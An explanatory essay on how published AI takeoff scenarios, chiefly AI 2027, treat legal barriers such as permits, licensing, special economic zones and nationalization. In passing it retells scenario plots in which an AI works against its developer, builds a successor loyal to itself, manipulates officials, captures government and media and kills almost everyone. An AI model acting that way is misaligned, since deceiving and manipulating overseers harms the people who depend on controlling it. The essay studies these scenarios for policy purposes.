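# How published AI takeoff scenarios portray legal barriers falling or holding

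## What takeoff scenarios are, and which laws stand between capable AI and its use

An AI takeoff is a period of months or a few years in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff scenario is a dated narrative of how one might unfold. Forecasters and government offices have published several since 2025. They tend to share a plot in which AI systems learn to do the work of skilled professionals, AI companies use them to build better systems, and the United States and China compete for the lead. They differ much more in how they treat the law. A highly capable system might be able to renew a prescription or plan a power plant, but somebody usually needs a licence or a permit first. Governments drop such rules under pressure in some scenarios, and keep them or write stricter ones in others.

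### Being able and being allowed

Some writers measure takeoff by what AI systems can do, others by what the economy produces, and the choice determines whether law can slow a takeoff at all. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, defines it by ability, as a general AI system's passage from some threshold, often human level, to superintelligence. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, uses more specific milestones. It measures the time from an "automated coder", which can replace the whole coding staff of an AI project, to a superintelligence whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than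 three.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff by world output instead. In his definition, quoted in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. A licensing law could delay a takeoff in output, because output grows only when people put the systems to work. The same law would do little to slow a takeoff in AI ability unless it restricted AI research.

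In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson estimated the time between AI that "could readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. His model's median was about three years. "Readily" means that organizations would find the necessary engineering and workflow changes profitable and could make them within a year if they prioritized them. This definition does not include legal permission, and Davidson listed the lag between developing and deploying AI among the things his framework ignores. Using his estimate to predict when AI will practice medicine therefore requires a separate assumption about medical law.

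The bar exam shows the same gap on a small scale. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this score reveals very little about the ability to practise law, because the exam emphasises recall of subject matter over skills that are harder to test. The argument from missing skills is weaker for newer models. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as equal to or better than that of human professionals in 83% of cases on a test of workplace tasks. But a model with every skill of a good lawyer would still have no licence, and Tawil counts the rules that protect licensed professionals among the obstacles to full automation.

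Law only partly explains the gap between what AI can do and how it is used, though. Tawil also describes unreliable systems and firms that take years to reorganize their work. Slow adoption alone is therefore weak evidence that a legal barrier is limiting AI's use.

### Kinds of legal barrier

A legal barrier is a rule that forbids, delays or raises the cost of using AI for some purpose. Most of these rules are older than modern AI, a point the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy stressed when it asked the public to name federal rules that hold AI back (*Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The office argued that existing law tends to be written on the assumption that a human makes the decision, supervises the process and answers for the result.

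Product approval is the most familiar kind of legal barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices as one reason AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The White House office saw a difficulty with AI diagnostic tools, because their makers may update them continuously, while regulators designed the device rules around discrete updates.

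AI needs physical infrastructure that depends on building and energy permits. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for British policymakers, gives an example in its Transformation Economy scenario. High energy prices and planning constraints keep Britain's supply of computing power below demand. This moves activity abroad rather than stopping it, as the country relies on European cloud providers and some of the profit leaves Britain.

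Professional licensing reserves certain acts, such as renewing a prescription, for qualified people. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, described the lines around medical work as "kind of sacred and legally defined" in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. He added that his department draws and redraws such lines all the time.

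Liability law makes someone pay for harm after it happens, rather than forbidding an activity in advance. In Slow Burn, the slowest of the British scenarios, legal liability is one reason organizations give AI systems little access or autonomy in 2030. In Transformation Economy, liability deters businesses less, because fast AI-based competitors have already taken the legal risk and push them to accept it too.

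Procurement rules limit how the government can buy AI. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the US Department of Defense starts buying much more from the leading AI company in late 2026, but bureaucracy and the procurement process slow integration.

Finally, some statutes and other rules address AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. The White House office gives a more modest example of a direct hindrance to AI, guidance that keeps federal employees from using AI on their work computers.

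### What can happen to a barrier

A legislature can repeal the rule, and the rule then binds nobody unless the legislature passes another. This is the most complete form of deregulation and usually needs the most votes. The White House office thought legislative change might be necessary where a statute requires a human decision-maker and gives officials no flexibility.

An official can waive the rule, leaving it on the books but lifting it for a place, a project or a period. The White House office recommended waivers, exemptions and pilot programs for cases where applying a rule more flexibly could still serve its purpose. In a special economic zone, the government similarly suspends or replaces some ordinary laws within a set area to attract or speed investment. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, sketched such zones in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex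 Ten. Superintelligent systems would get some land, perhaps desert, and fill it with factories free of the usual regulations.

A company can also avoid a legal barrier because its activity doesn't require permission. Alexander distinguishes the bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as computing power, from those that slow automation, such as factory construction and regulation. An AI company that automates its own research inside a data center runs into limits on computing power long before it needs a drug approval or a medical licence.

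An agency can process applications faster without changing its rules. In Take-Off, the most extreme of the British scenarios, clinical trials still happen but move at unprecedented speed, with some bottlenecks remaining. Applicants still have to meet the same standard, though the faster process may feel like deregulation. Clearer guidance can similarly end delays caused by doubt about what the law requires.

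A state can also replace the barrier with stricter control. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China keep nearly all advanced chips in data centers that both countries license and audit. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments also confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones, which all parties monitor heavily. He had earlier used that term for land free of normal regulation, which is nearly the opposite legal arrangement.

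More than one of these outcomes can occur in the same scenario. In Take-Off, regulation mostly fails to slow the adoption of AI, but "deregulation" would be an incomplete description because a partnership between the US government and the leading companies controls access to the best systems. The United States keeps exclusive early access, close allies get limited access some months later, and the public gets access several months after that.

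Many of the stories explain such changes by race pressure, the incentive to drop precautions because a rival state or company may get ahead. The AI Futures Project concludes from *AI 2027* that an international race toward superintelligence will lead to cutting corners on safety. Alexander argues that if thorough automation yields growth of 50% a year and a half-hearted effort yields 25%, a country that delays by more than a year or so is committing "slow-motion national suicide". If both economies started at the same size, the faster one would be about two and a half times as large as the slower one after five years. Race pressure gives officials a motive to waive a rule, but they still need the legal power to do so. They may also respond by tightening state control, as the American government does in *Take-Off*.

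### The texts and their genres

Four published texts cover much of the range of opinion on what will, or should, happen to these barriers.

| Text | Author | Date | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Forecast |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Narayanan and Kapoor, for the Knight First Amendment Institute | April 2025 | Worldview essay |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Government Office for Science | June 2026 | Planning exercise |
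| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Recommendation |

A scenario's genre determines what evidence would count against it. *AI 2027* states that "our goal is predictive accuracy", though a footnote expresses the hope that its events will not happen. If superintelligence arrives and no government lifts its ordinary rules for it, the scenario will have been wrong about law. Its dates call for more caution, because a note from November 2025 explains that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year for human-level general AI at publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. A late arrival would not by itself refute the scenario's predictions about what governments will do.

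*AI 2040* is "a recommendation, not a prediction", according to its authors, so it would not be refuted if Washington and Beijing never signed the agreement it describes. A critic would have to show that the plan was unworkable or undesirable. The authors invite criticism of its workability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that many plans fail once somebody works through how to implement them, a test he calls "scenario scrutiny". The story is deliberately unrealistic in one respect. According to Alexander, the authors have the United States make only good choices, while other countries have to behave believably. The American legislation in *AI 2040* therefore shows what the authors want, and only the foreign reactions reflect what they expect.

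The British planning exercise does not estimate how likely its scenarios are, so it can describe tight legal limits in Slow Burn and almost none in Take-Off without contradiction. It also leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against each scenario. Take-Off is therefore not evidence that the government would choose not to intervene.

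Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to classify because they present their view, that AI will transform the economy over decades, as a description, a prediction and a prescription at once. They aim to describe the median outcome but attach no numbers to it. They write that societies "probably will not (and should not)" let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments with people and organizations. Events can prove only the prediction wrong, so the "should not" needs a separate argument.

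### Questions for every text

A reader can compare these very different works by asking the same questions of each: which barrier is at stake, what happens to it, by what legal instrument, who acts, why, and how fast. An actual waiver in Utah provides an example of full answers.

The barrier there is medical licensing. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) signed a twelve-month "regulatory mitigation agreement" with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system handles prescription renewals. The agreement is a contract under a program that the state legislature created in 2024, and Boyd's office and the state's licensing division run the pilot. According to the department's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the waiver only lets the system renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start new ones, change a treatment or handle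 controlled substances. In the department's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026), officials say they want to learn whether a company can use AI safely enough to merit temporary relief, and they do not cite rivalry with China as a reason.

How fast this happened depends on whether one measures to the agreement or to the point when the system can act alone. The agreement came about two years after the statute, but in phase one a physician must still approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review each renewal soon after the system issues it, and in phase three they review only random samples. In April 2026 the pilot was still in phase one. The state had received no report of a serious safety incident, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits.

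That month, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the program immediately. Officials refused a day later, pointing to the physician's review of every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory, so the doctors could object to the waiver but not block it.

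## AI 2027: rules waived in special economic zones

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has two endings, and in both, robot factories in special economic zones are exempt from the usual rules. The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over most of its research during 2027, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, that stays a few months behind. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and executives, whose vote determines the ending. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself, and by mid-2030 AI has killed almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to reassess, and OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a series of safer models.

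The AI 2027 forecasters wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation, then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control. They therefore seem to expect the zones whether or not the AI is trustworthy. They are less sure of dates and details. The zones come in 2028, and AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the later parts.

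### The zones in the two endings

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the zones | Around mid-2028 | Announced in February 2028, running by May |
| Reason | Faster military buildup | Rapid buildup of a robot economy |
| AI directing production | Agent-5 | Safer-3 and its successor |
| A million robots a month | By the end of 2028 | Projected for mid-2028 |
| Public mood | Content, with generous support for people who lose jobs | Mostly wants AI to stop |

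In AI 2027's race ending, the AI Agent-5 makes the case for the zones. It persuades American commanders that DeepCent's systems are helping China develop frightening new arms, and it promises weapons that can resist them within a few months. Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments then create networks of zones "where AI acts as central planner and red tape is waived", as the AI Futures Project puts it. Investors supply trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for very high pay. Agent-5 directs these workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of factory construction. The factories make some weapons and consumer goods, but most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity.

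In the slowdown ending, the President asks for advice from Safer-3, a model that outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task. It lays out three strategies: hold back US AI and let China overtake it, race hard, or make a deal. He chooses to race, and the United States and China both announce special economic zones for building a robot economy "without the usual red tape".

The zones appear some months earlier in the slowdown ending, which has the weaker AI, than in the race ending. The race ending places them around the middle of 2028, even though Agent-5 is far beyond the best human researchers by November 2027. AI 2027 doesn't explain the difference. So even in the scenario, the date of a waiver depends on political decisions as well as on what the AI can do.

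The zones also continue after the rivalry that produced them ends. In the race ending, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop their arms buildup. By the end of that year the zones are overcrowded with robots and factories, and governments around the world create more of them. AI 2027 calls this "not a hard sell" because early investors have become trillionaires. In early 2030 the only land left for the robot economy is where people live. The AI has little trouble getting permission to use it, given the money at stake and what AI 2027 describes as "the total capture of government and media". In the slowdown ending, robots and factories are still multiplying in October 2028, three months after a treaty. Race pressure explains the first waivers, but profit and AI influence over government sustain the later ones, so an agreement with China would not be enough to bring the old rules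 back.

### Rules that stay in force

Military purchasing is one of the first barriers to slow OpenBrain's expansion. In late 2026 the Pentagon hires the company through an Other Transaction Authority contract, which is exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules, and gives it a high-priority rating. The Pentagon's bureaucracy still slows integration. The AI Futures Project is "not at all confident" about this kind of contract and chose it for concreteness. Still, the episode is a reason for caution about the zones, because the delay occurs even with a legal shortcut.

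The White House later uses the same contract, rather than a statute, to impose new rules on OpenBrain. In February 2027 it adds security requirements. By May the contract requires a security clearance for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and officials expedite the paperwork so that most employees get one in time. In October the White House amends the contract to create the Oversight Committee. Amendments don't need a vote in Congress, which helps explain how the executive branch keeps up with events.

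Congress and the courts have much less influence. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. The company therefore focuses on the White House, which can also help it by cutting red tape, overriding state legislation and perhaps slowing its competitors.

In July 2027, the trailing American AI companies realize that they can't keep up and push for immediate rules to slow OpenBrain. This first attempt at new regulation fails because OpenBrain already has the President's support. After the leak in October, Congress subpoenas officials, executives and safety researchers, and many legislators call stopping AI their top priority, but neither of the scenario's endings includes a law that stops it. In the slowdown ending, Congress does pass payments for displaced workers, similar to those of the COVID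 pandemic, so it can still legislate during the takeoff, at least on spending.

In both endings, AI 2027 describes the Food and Drug Administration processing new medicines faster, but it describes no waiver of the approval requirement. In the race ending, new medicines arrive weekly in mid-2028 and go through the agency at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed". In the slowdown ending, the speed is also unprecedented, but the agency has help from "superintelligent Safer-4 bureaucrats" and the process is no longer described as slow.

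AI 2027 doesn't say how long an approval takes, and "excruciatingly slow" may mean slow relative to the AIs' speed of thought. Agent-5's copies think about 200 times as fast as a person, so a six-month review would last a century on their timescale, though it could be very short by present standards. In the race ending, most diseases have cures by late 2029, which implies that drug approval delayed them by perhaps a year and a half at most.

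In AI 2027, governments waive the rules for factories but keep them for medicines. Rivalry between countries is a natural explanation, since a robot factory adds to a country's military strength and a new cancer drug mostly doesn't. A waiver might also save less time for medicines, because clinical trials have to wait for diseases to progress and drugs to work. AI 2027 gives neither reason. Both fit the early zones better than the later part of the race ending, where officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. By then the AI could presumably have had the approval rules changed if that had served its goals.

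Some rules in *AI 2027* become stricter. The White House tightens controls on chip exports in August 2027, and in the slowdown ending it also requires location tracking on all chips. "Deregulation" is therefore too broad a description of the scenario's legal changes. *AI 2027* uses the word metaphorically for Agent-4, which regards OpenBrain's written rules for its behavior much as many chief executives regard industry regulations, and which designs Agent-5 to follow a different set.

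### Why the builders get what they ask for

Scott Alexander makes the fullest argument for the zones in a post on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines the first superintelligent systems in data centers, eager to automate the economy. Systems that share human goals would want to cure cancer and create prosperity, while hostile ones would want an industrial base that could keep running after they had killed everyone. Both would ask for money, government support and factories, and Alexander predicts that they would get all three.

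Alexander thinks an AI company could easily raise the money to buy factories, because anyone offered a share in a superintelligence would take it. In 2025, OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined, and Alexander writes that it could buy Ford "tomorrow". In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by February 2028. Just 0.1% of its shares would pay for $10 billion worth of car plants, whose owners are eager for a partnership anyway.

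Government support matters most for legal barriers, because buying a factory doesn't exempt the buyer from the rules that apply to it. Alexander expects that support partly because of China, and his argument depends on the gap between 50% and 25% annual growth. After three years, the faster-growing economy would be about 3.4 times its original size, and the slower one would have about doubled. If they started at the same size, the faster one would be 1.7 times as large as the other.

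That is a serious gap, but it takes years to develop. Suppose a country delays for one year, roughly the longest delay Alexander thinks a country can tolerate, growing at 25% while it debates its rules and at 50% after that. Its economy will be a sixth smaller than that of a rival that grew at 50% from the start, and will stay a sixth smaller as long as both keep growing at the same rate. It will reach any given size about five months after its rival does.

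Five months could still be decisive if the leader used them to win a war or disarm its opponent. In *AI 2027*, officials consider a lead of two or three months important enough to risk losing control of the AI. The case for haste therefore depends on what a state can do with a short military lead, which the growth figures don't show. Alexander also gives those figures as an illustration, without deriving them, and doesn't say how much of the difference between 25% and 50% comes from regulation. Even the slower country would double its economy in about three years, against roughly twenty for the modern world economy, so its citizens might reasonably think some environmental review was worth the slower growth.

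The characters in AI 2027 treat the race with China as a reason to hurry, whatever their position in it. In the slowdown ending, the President fears that holding back would let China win. In the race ending, China is three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders reply, "Why stop when we are winning?" If officials reasoned this way, a bigger American lead would not make them more patient.

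Alexander's other reason for expecting government support, given on Astral Codex Ten, is that persuasion and politics are skills a system can learn, so superintelligences would generally get what they want. In the race ending, for example, Agent-5 advises senior officials and trades favors among politicians. The authors think the plot would still work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. If they are right, AI companies could win waivers without citing a foreign rival.

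Carl Shulman, a researcher whose picture of life after superhuman AI has been influential, discussed these pressures in two interviews in 2024. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he considers the objection that people might demand more safety and security. International competition makes that demand harder to satisfy, because a government that gives its voters the caution they want will still have to deal with countries that chose growth, and it may loosen its own rules to keep up with them. The effect would be strongest for rules on factories, energy and weapons, which directly affect national power.

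In the second interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman describes how an AI adviser might help a government that wants a vaccine quickly. It would point out where the system was defeating its own purpose, and could tell officials that cancelling a particular regulation would get them the vaccine earlier. Such advice could weaken a legal barrier even in a country with no rivals, by making the rule's drawbacks obvious. It would also apply to medicine, where *AI 2027* leaves the legal barrier in place. An honest adviser might also show that some rules prevent more deaths than they cause.

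But Shulman also told 80,000 Hours that political momentum for measures such as a pause would be much greater once there was clear evidence of spectacular AI capabilities. In *AI 2027*, such momentum surges after the October leak. It leads to a government committee and, in one ending, a few months of caution, but it doesn't prevent the zones.

### From car plants to a million robots

The production figures in the slowdown ending indicate how fast the zones would have to work. The United States builds about one million cars a month. The AI Futures Project estimates that converting a tenth of the car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, or one robot for every car the plants used to make. It then projects a million robots a month by the middle of 2028. The conversion it describes would therefore supply only a tenth of that output.

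If car plants made one robot in place of each car, producing a million robots a month would take every car plant in the country. Smaller robots would require fewer plants. AI 2027 puts the weight of a Tesla at about two tons, so plants that make 100,000 of them a month produce about 200,000 tons of machinery, or 200 kilograms for each of a million robots. That is plenty for a humanoid, but the projection also includes autonomous vehicles and specialized assembly-line equipment. Weight is also a crude measure, since a robot hand may be much harder to make than a car door of the same weight.

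The robots could also build more factories. In the race ending, the zone economy would double in about a year on its own, and somewhat faster because it trades with the rest of the economy. Increasing output tenfold, from 100,000 to a million, takes a little more than three doublings, or more than three years at one doubling a year. Output would have to double every five or six weeks to grow that much between February and midsummer. Most of the missing robots would therefore have to come from converting much more of existing industry or getting far more robots out of each plant.

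The AI Futures Project concedes that factories in its scenario are converted faster than assembly lines ever have been, but argues that superintelligences would run the whole process. They could watch a worker through a phone camera and explain where to install each part, while talking to every supplier and tracking every delivery. As a precedent, the group cites a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centers in about a tenth of the usual time. It takes the remark with a "massive grain of salt" and says it would otherwise have projected much faster growth. It assumes that conversion would go about five times as fast as in the Second World War, and calls this a reasonable guess but a very uncertain one.

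On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander summarizes the forecast as saying that superintelligence can do in one year what bureaucrats of the 1940s did in three, and admits that he is skeptical. He adds that his co-authors have done their research and that his only grounds for objecting are "vague heuristics". The speedup in his summary is threefold, whereas a fivefold one would cut three years to about seven months. He doubts the pace of construction but not that the government would cooperate.

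AI managers could plausibly prevent many of the delays that come from missing parts and confused instructions. They would do less about machine tools that take months to build, and AI 2027 agrees that the bottleneck is physical. Better management also doesn't remove the need for permits, though permits matter less for the first 100,000 robots than for the rest. A car plant already has a building, a power connection and permission to manufacture, so its owner could probably convert much of it under ordinary law. A waiver would save the most time on new factories, mines and power plants.

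Alexander similarly calls the zones a "next-stage solution", because the builders might at first have to use existing car factories with human workers in a normal city, probably around Detroit. He suggests that zones of a few blocks might help even there. That would be harder than in the desert he has in mind for later, because city residents can complain about noise and pollution.

### The missing legal step

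Neither ending describes a statute, a vote in Congress or a lawsuit over the zones. Elsewhere, when the White House considers using the Defense Production Act to take computing power from OpenBrain's competitors, AI 2027 warns that doing so against the will of their chief executives would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". It gives no similar warning about the zones, although they would affect many more people, including factory workers and neighbors, as well as state governments.

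An American president can lift a rule only with authority from the Constitution or a statute. For a new factory, federal law covers much of pollution and workplace safety, states issue many of the permits, and cities and counties usually decide what can be built on a piece of land. Even the White House science office accepted that Congress may have to act where a statute leaves officials no flexibility. Overriding state law also generally requires a valid federal law. A president who wanted to exempt zones from nearly all these rules would need a new act of Congress or a very broad reading of existing emergency powers, which opponents could challenge in court.

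The special economic zones pose a problem for AI 2027's account of American politics, which portrays Congress as too slow and divided to stop OpenBrain. Scott Alexander likewise writes on Astral Codex Ten that a takeoff this fast would leave no time for safety legislation. A Congress that can't pass a safety law in time may not be able to pass a law creating the zones either. The President could act alone, but then the courts would matter more, and a judge can suspend a government action long before reaching a final decision.

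The problem is smaller in the race ending, where legislators might well approve the zones quickly. By mid-2028, Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior officials, and the most powerful members of Congress have been able to talk to it for months. Politics has become less partisan, and people are happy to let AI replace them at work. The legal forecast then depends on the earlier forecasts that AI will be very persuasive and that its gains will reach the people who lose their jobs.

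In the slowdown ending, the government sets up the zones under much less favorable conditions, in an election year and against the wishes of most voters. When the zones begin in February 2028, job losses are accelerating and populists across the political spectrum are demanding stricter controls on AI. In March most voters want AI to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval is about −20%. The Vice President, who is running for president, campaigns on having restrained the company and avoids mentioning the administration's record of pushing AI forward. In May OpenBrain releases a model with secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI, but the zones are already operating by then.

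The zones could go ahead despite public opposition. All the candidates promise some combination of beating China and staying safe, so the White House could present the zones as a defense project. Investors and factory owners would lobby for them, and a voter who dislikes AI might not object to a factory in a distant desert. China's leaders would probably face fewer obstacles. In AI 2027, the General Secretary starts to merge the country's AI research in 2026 and to create a secure development zone for it at a nuclear power plant. If Congress or the courts delayed the American zones while China's went ahead, the White House would face more pressure to race.

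The omission therefore affects the dates more than the general direction of the forecast. In the slowdown ending, the zones begin operating about three months after they are announced. A six-month injunction would triple that time and could push production of a million robots a month from mid-2028 to around the end of the year, when the race ending reaches the same figure. A longer legal fight, or one the opponents won, would weaken the forecast more. *AI 2027* relies on the assumption that a president can lift a large body of federal, state and local rules within a few months, even when most of the public wants AI stopped.

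## Nationalization scenarios: the government takes control of AI companies

A government that finds it hard to lift the rules for a private AI company could take control of the company instead. Strictly, nationalization means that the state owns the business, but writers on AI also use the word when shareholders keep the company and officials direct its work through contracts, orders or seats on a governing committee. Government control can weaken some legal barriers and strengthen others. Officials who need electricity for their own AI project have a reason to remove the permit requirements that delay power plants, but if they see AI as a weapon, they also have a reason to restrict who can work on it.

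### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest case for a takeover in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. One of the essays, *IV. The Project*, predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. He expects a few hundred top researchers to move to a secure site, the leading companies to merge their efforts, and superintelligence to follow by about 2030. He presents this mainly as a prediction, and he is much less sure that the project will be any good.

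Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He argues that officials who believed this would not leave the technology to a startup. Elected governments command the armed forces, he notes, while a private company with superintelligence might give its chief executive the means to overthrow the government. He also doubts that any company could protect its models from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies, and thinks security alone is almost reason enough for the project.

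Aschenbrenner rejects ordinary regulation because he expects AI to improve too quickly for it. Agencies take years to develop safety standards, but during a takeoff somebody might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run by three months, based on ambiguous evidence of danger and amid reports that China has stolen the current model. He wants a military-style chain of command for such decisions.

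He relies on the COVID pandemic for the timing. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in authority took the virus seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started late. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his early research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Both examples support the idea that Washington reacts late and then on a huge scale, but neither involved taking over an existing industry. Governors closed businesses under public health powers they already had, and the army built its bomb factories from scratch.

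*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* raises another objection. Modern armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet, yet private firms produce most of these, and the government is often not even the largest customer. Aschenbrenner's best reply is probably that AI is easier to steal. A spy who copies the plans of a power station still has to build one, but a stolen model will run on any large enough set of chips. This is a good reason for the government to control security at AI companies, but a weaker reason to control everything else they do.

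### Rules he expects to go, and controls he expects to arrive

Aschenbrenner discusses permits in a separate chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster." He projects that the largest group of AI chips in 2030 will need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of the electricity the United States produces. Natural gas from about 1,200 new wells could supply that power, and 40 rigs drilling three wells a month each could finish the wells in ten months. The gas power plants would take about two years to build and cost around $100 billion.

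Aschenbrenner blames the law for most of the remaining delay. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates long-distance transmission lines, and state commissions regulate utilities. He says these rules and other permit requirements make projects that should take a few years take a decade or more. He wants NEPA exemptions, federal control of transmission permits, power to override utility regulation, and federal help in obtaining land. He also wants the technology companies to set aside their voluntary climate commitments.

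Aschenbrenner recommends this agenda rather than predicting it, but his prediction of a government project partly depends on it. A power plant that started a ten-year approval process in 2024 would miss the 2030 cluster by at least four years. Such delays would affect the first AGI less, because he thinks it will probably need a cluster costing $100 billion or less, which on his figures would use about 10 gigawatts and a few percent of American gas. Energy law would therefore matter most for running superintelligence on a large scale.

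He expects the people and models inside the project to be far more restricted than they are now. Researchers would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified information, and have less freedom to leave. The government would guard the data centers, keep military uses for itself, enforce safety norms, and try to prevent other countries from building superintelligence. Some of this would need new law or very attractive contracts. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* points out that researchers could respond to a seizure by leaving.

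Aschenbrenner leaves the legal form of the takeover open. He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers. The companies would agree to it "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Unlike the AI Futures Project in its account of the zones, he gives Congress a role. He thinks it will have to approve trillions of dollars in spending, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials.

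### Control without ownership

Convergence Analysis, a research group, considers comparisons with the Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive". Its 2024 paper *Soft Nationalization* points out that the AI industry already has more than $1 trillion in private funding. The group expects officials to tighten control one policy lever at a time as security concerns grow, until regulation is hard to distinguish from nationalization. It expects them to nationalize companies fully only as a last resort.

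The group also separates ownership from control. A government may care about hacking, weapons and keeping technology from China, but have little interest in how a company sells its chatbot. If contracts and orders give officials the control they want, buying the company would be expensive and add little. This position is closer to Aschenbrenner's than the criticism of the Manhattan Project suggests, since he also expects private contractors to remain. The legal risks differ, though, because a single ruling could stop a forced merger entirely, while each measure in a gradual takeover needs its own legal authority, so a judge could block one and leave the others in place.

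In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the soft approach leads to something very close to a merger. In the slowdown ending, in November 2027, the President invokes the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain. Most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI-relevant total rises from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders join the Oversight Committee, which now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The whole committee must approve changes to the written rules for OpenBrain's models. Its members can read one another's conversations with the AI, so nobody can use it to plot in secret.

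The extra computing power lets OpenBrain regain the lead it gave up to rebuild its models more safely. OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival DeepCent, which implies that DeepCent has about 10% of the world's supply. If the other American companies had kept their chips, OpenBrain would have had only twice as much as DeepCent.

According to a footnote, the transfer is legally possible because the leaders of the five companies cooperate. They do not sue, and they accept token payments instead of holding out for enormous sums. Their distrust of OpenBrain's safety record and their places in the new project give them reason to cooperate. But chief executives of public companies also have duties to their shareholders, who might object to giving up very expensive data centers for a token price. The transfer therefore also depends on the shareholders not suing.

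### What the Defense Production Act permits

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets a federal agency attach a priority rating to an order that serves national defense. The supplier must then put that order ahead of unrated work, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse*. An AI company with a rated contract might have to serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers.

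A company still has some grounds for refusing a rated order. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, it can normally reject the order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or wants something the company does not supply. It can also refuse to sell a product that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. An AI company might make that argument about a model it had never released. However, the department can direct a company to accept the order anyway.

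The same title lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which could plausibly include AI chips and data center time. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the government could use this authority to reserve so much computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a leading model. Every company would keep its owners, but the effect would be similar to nationalization. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market.

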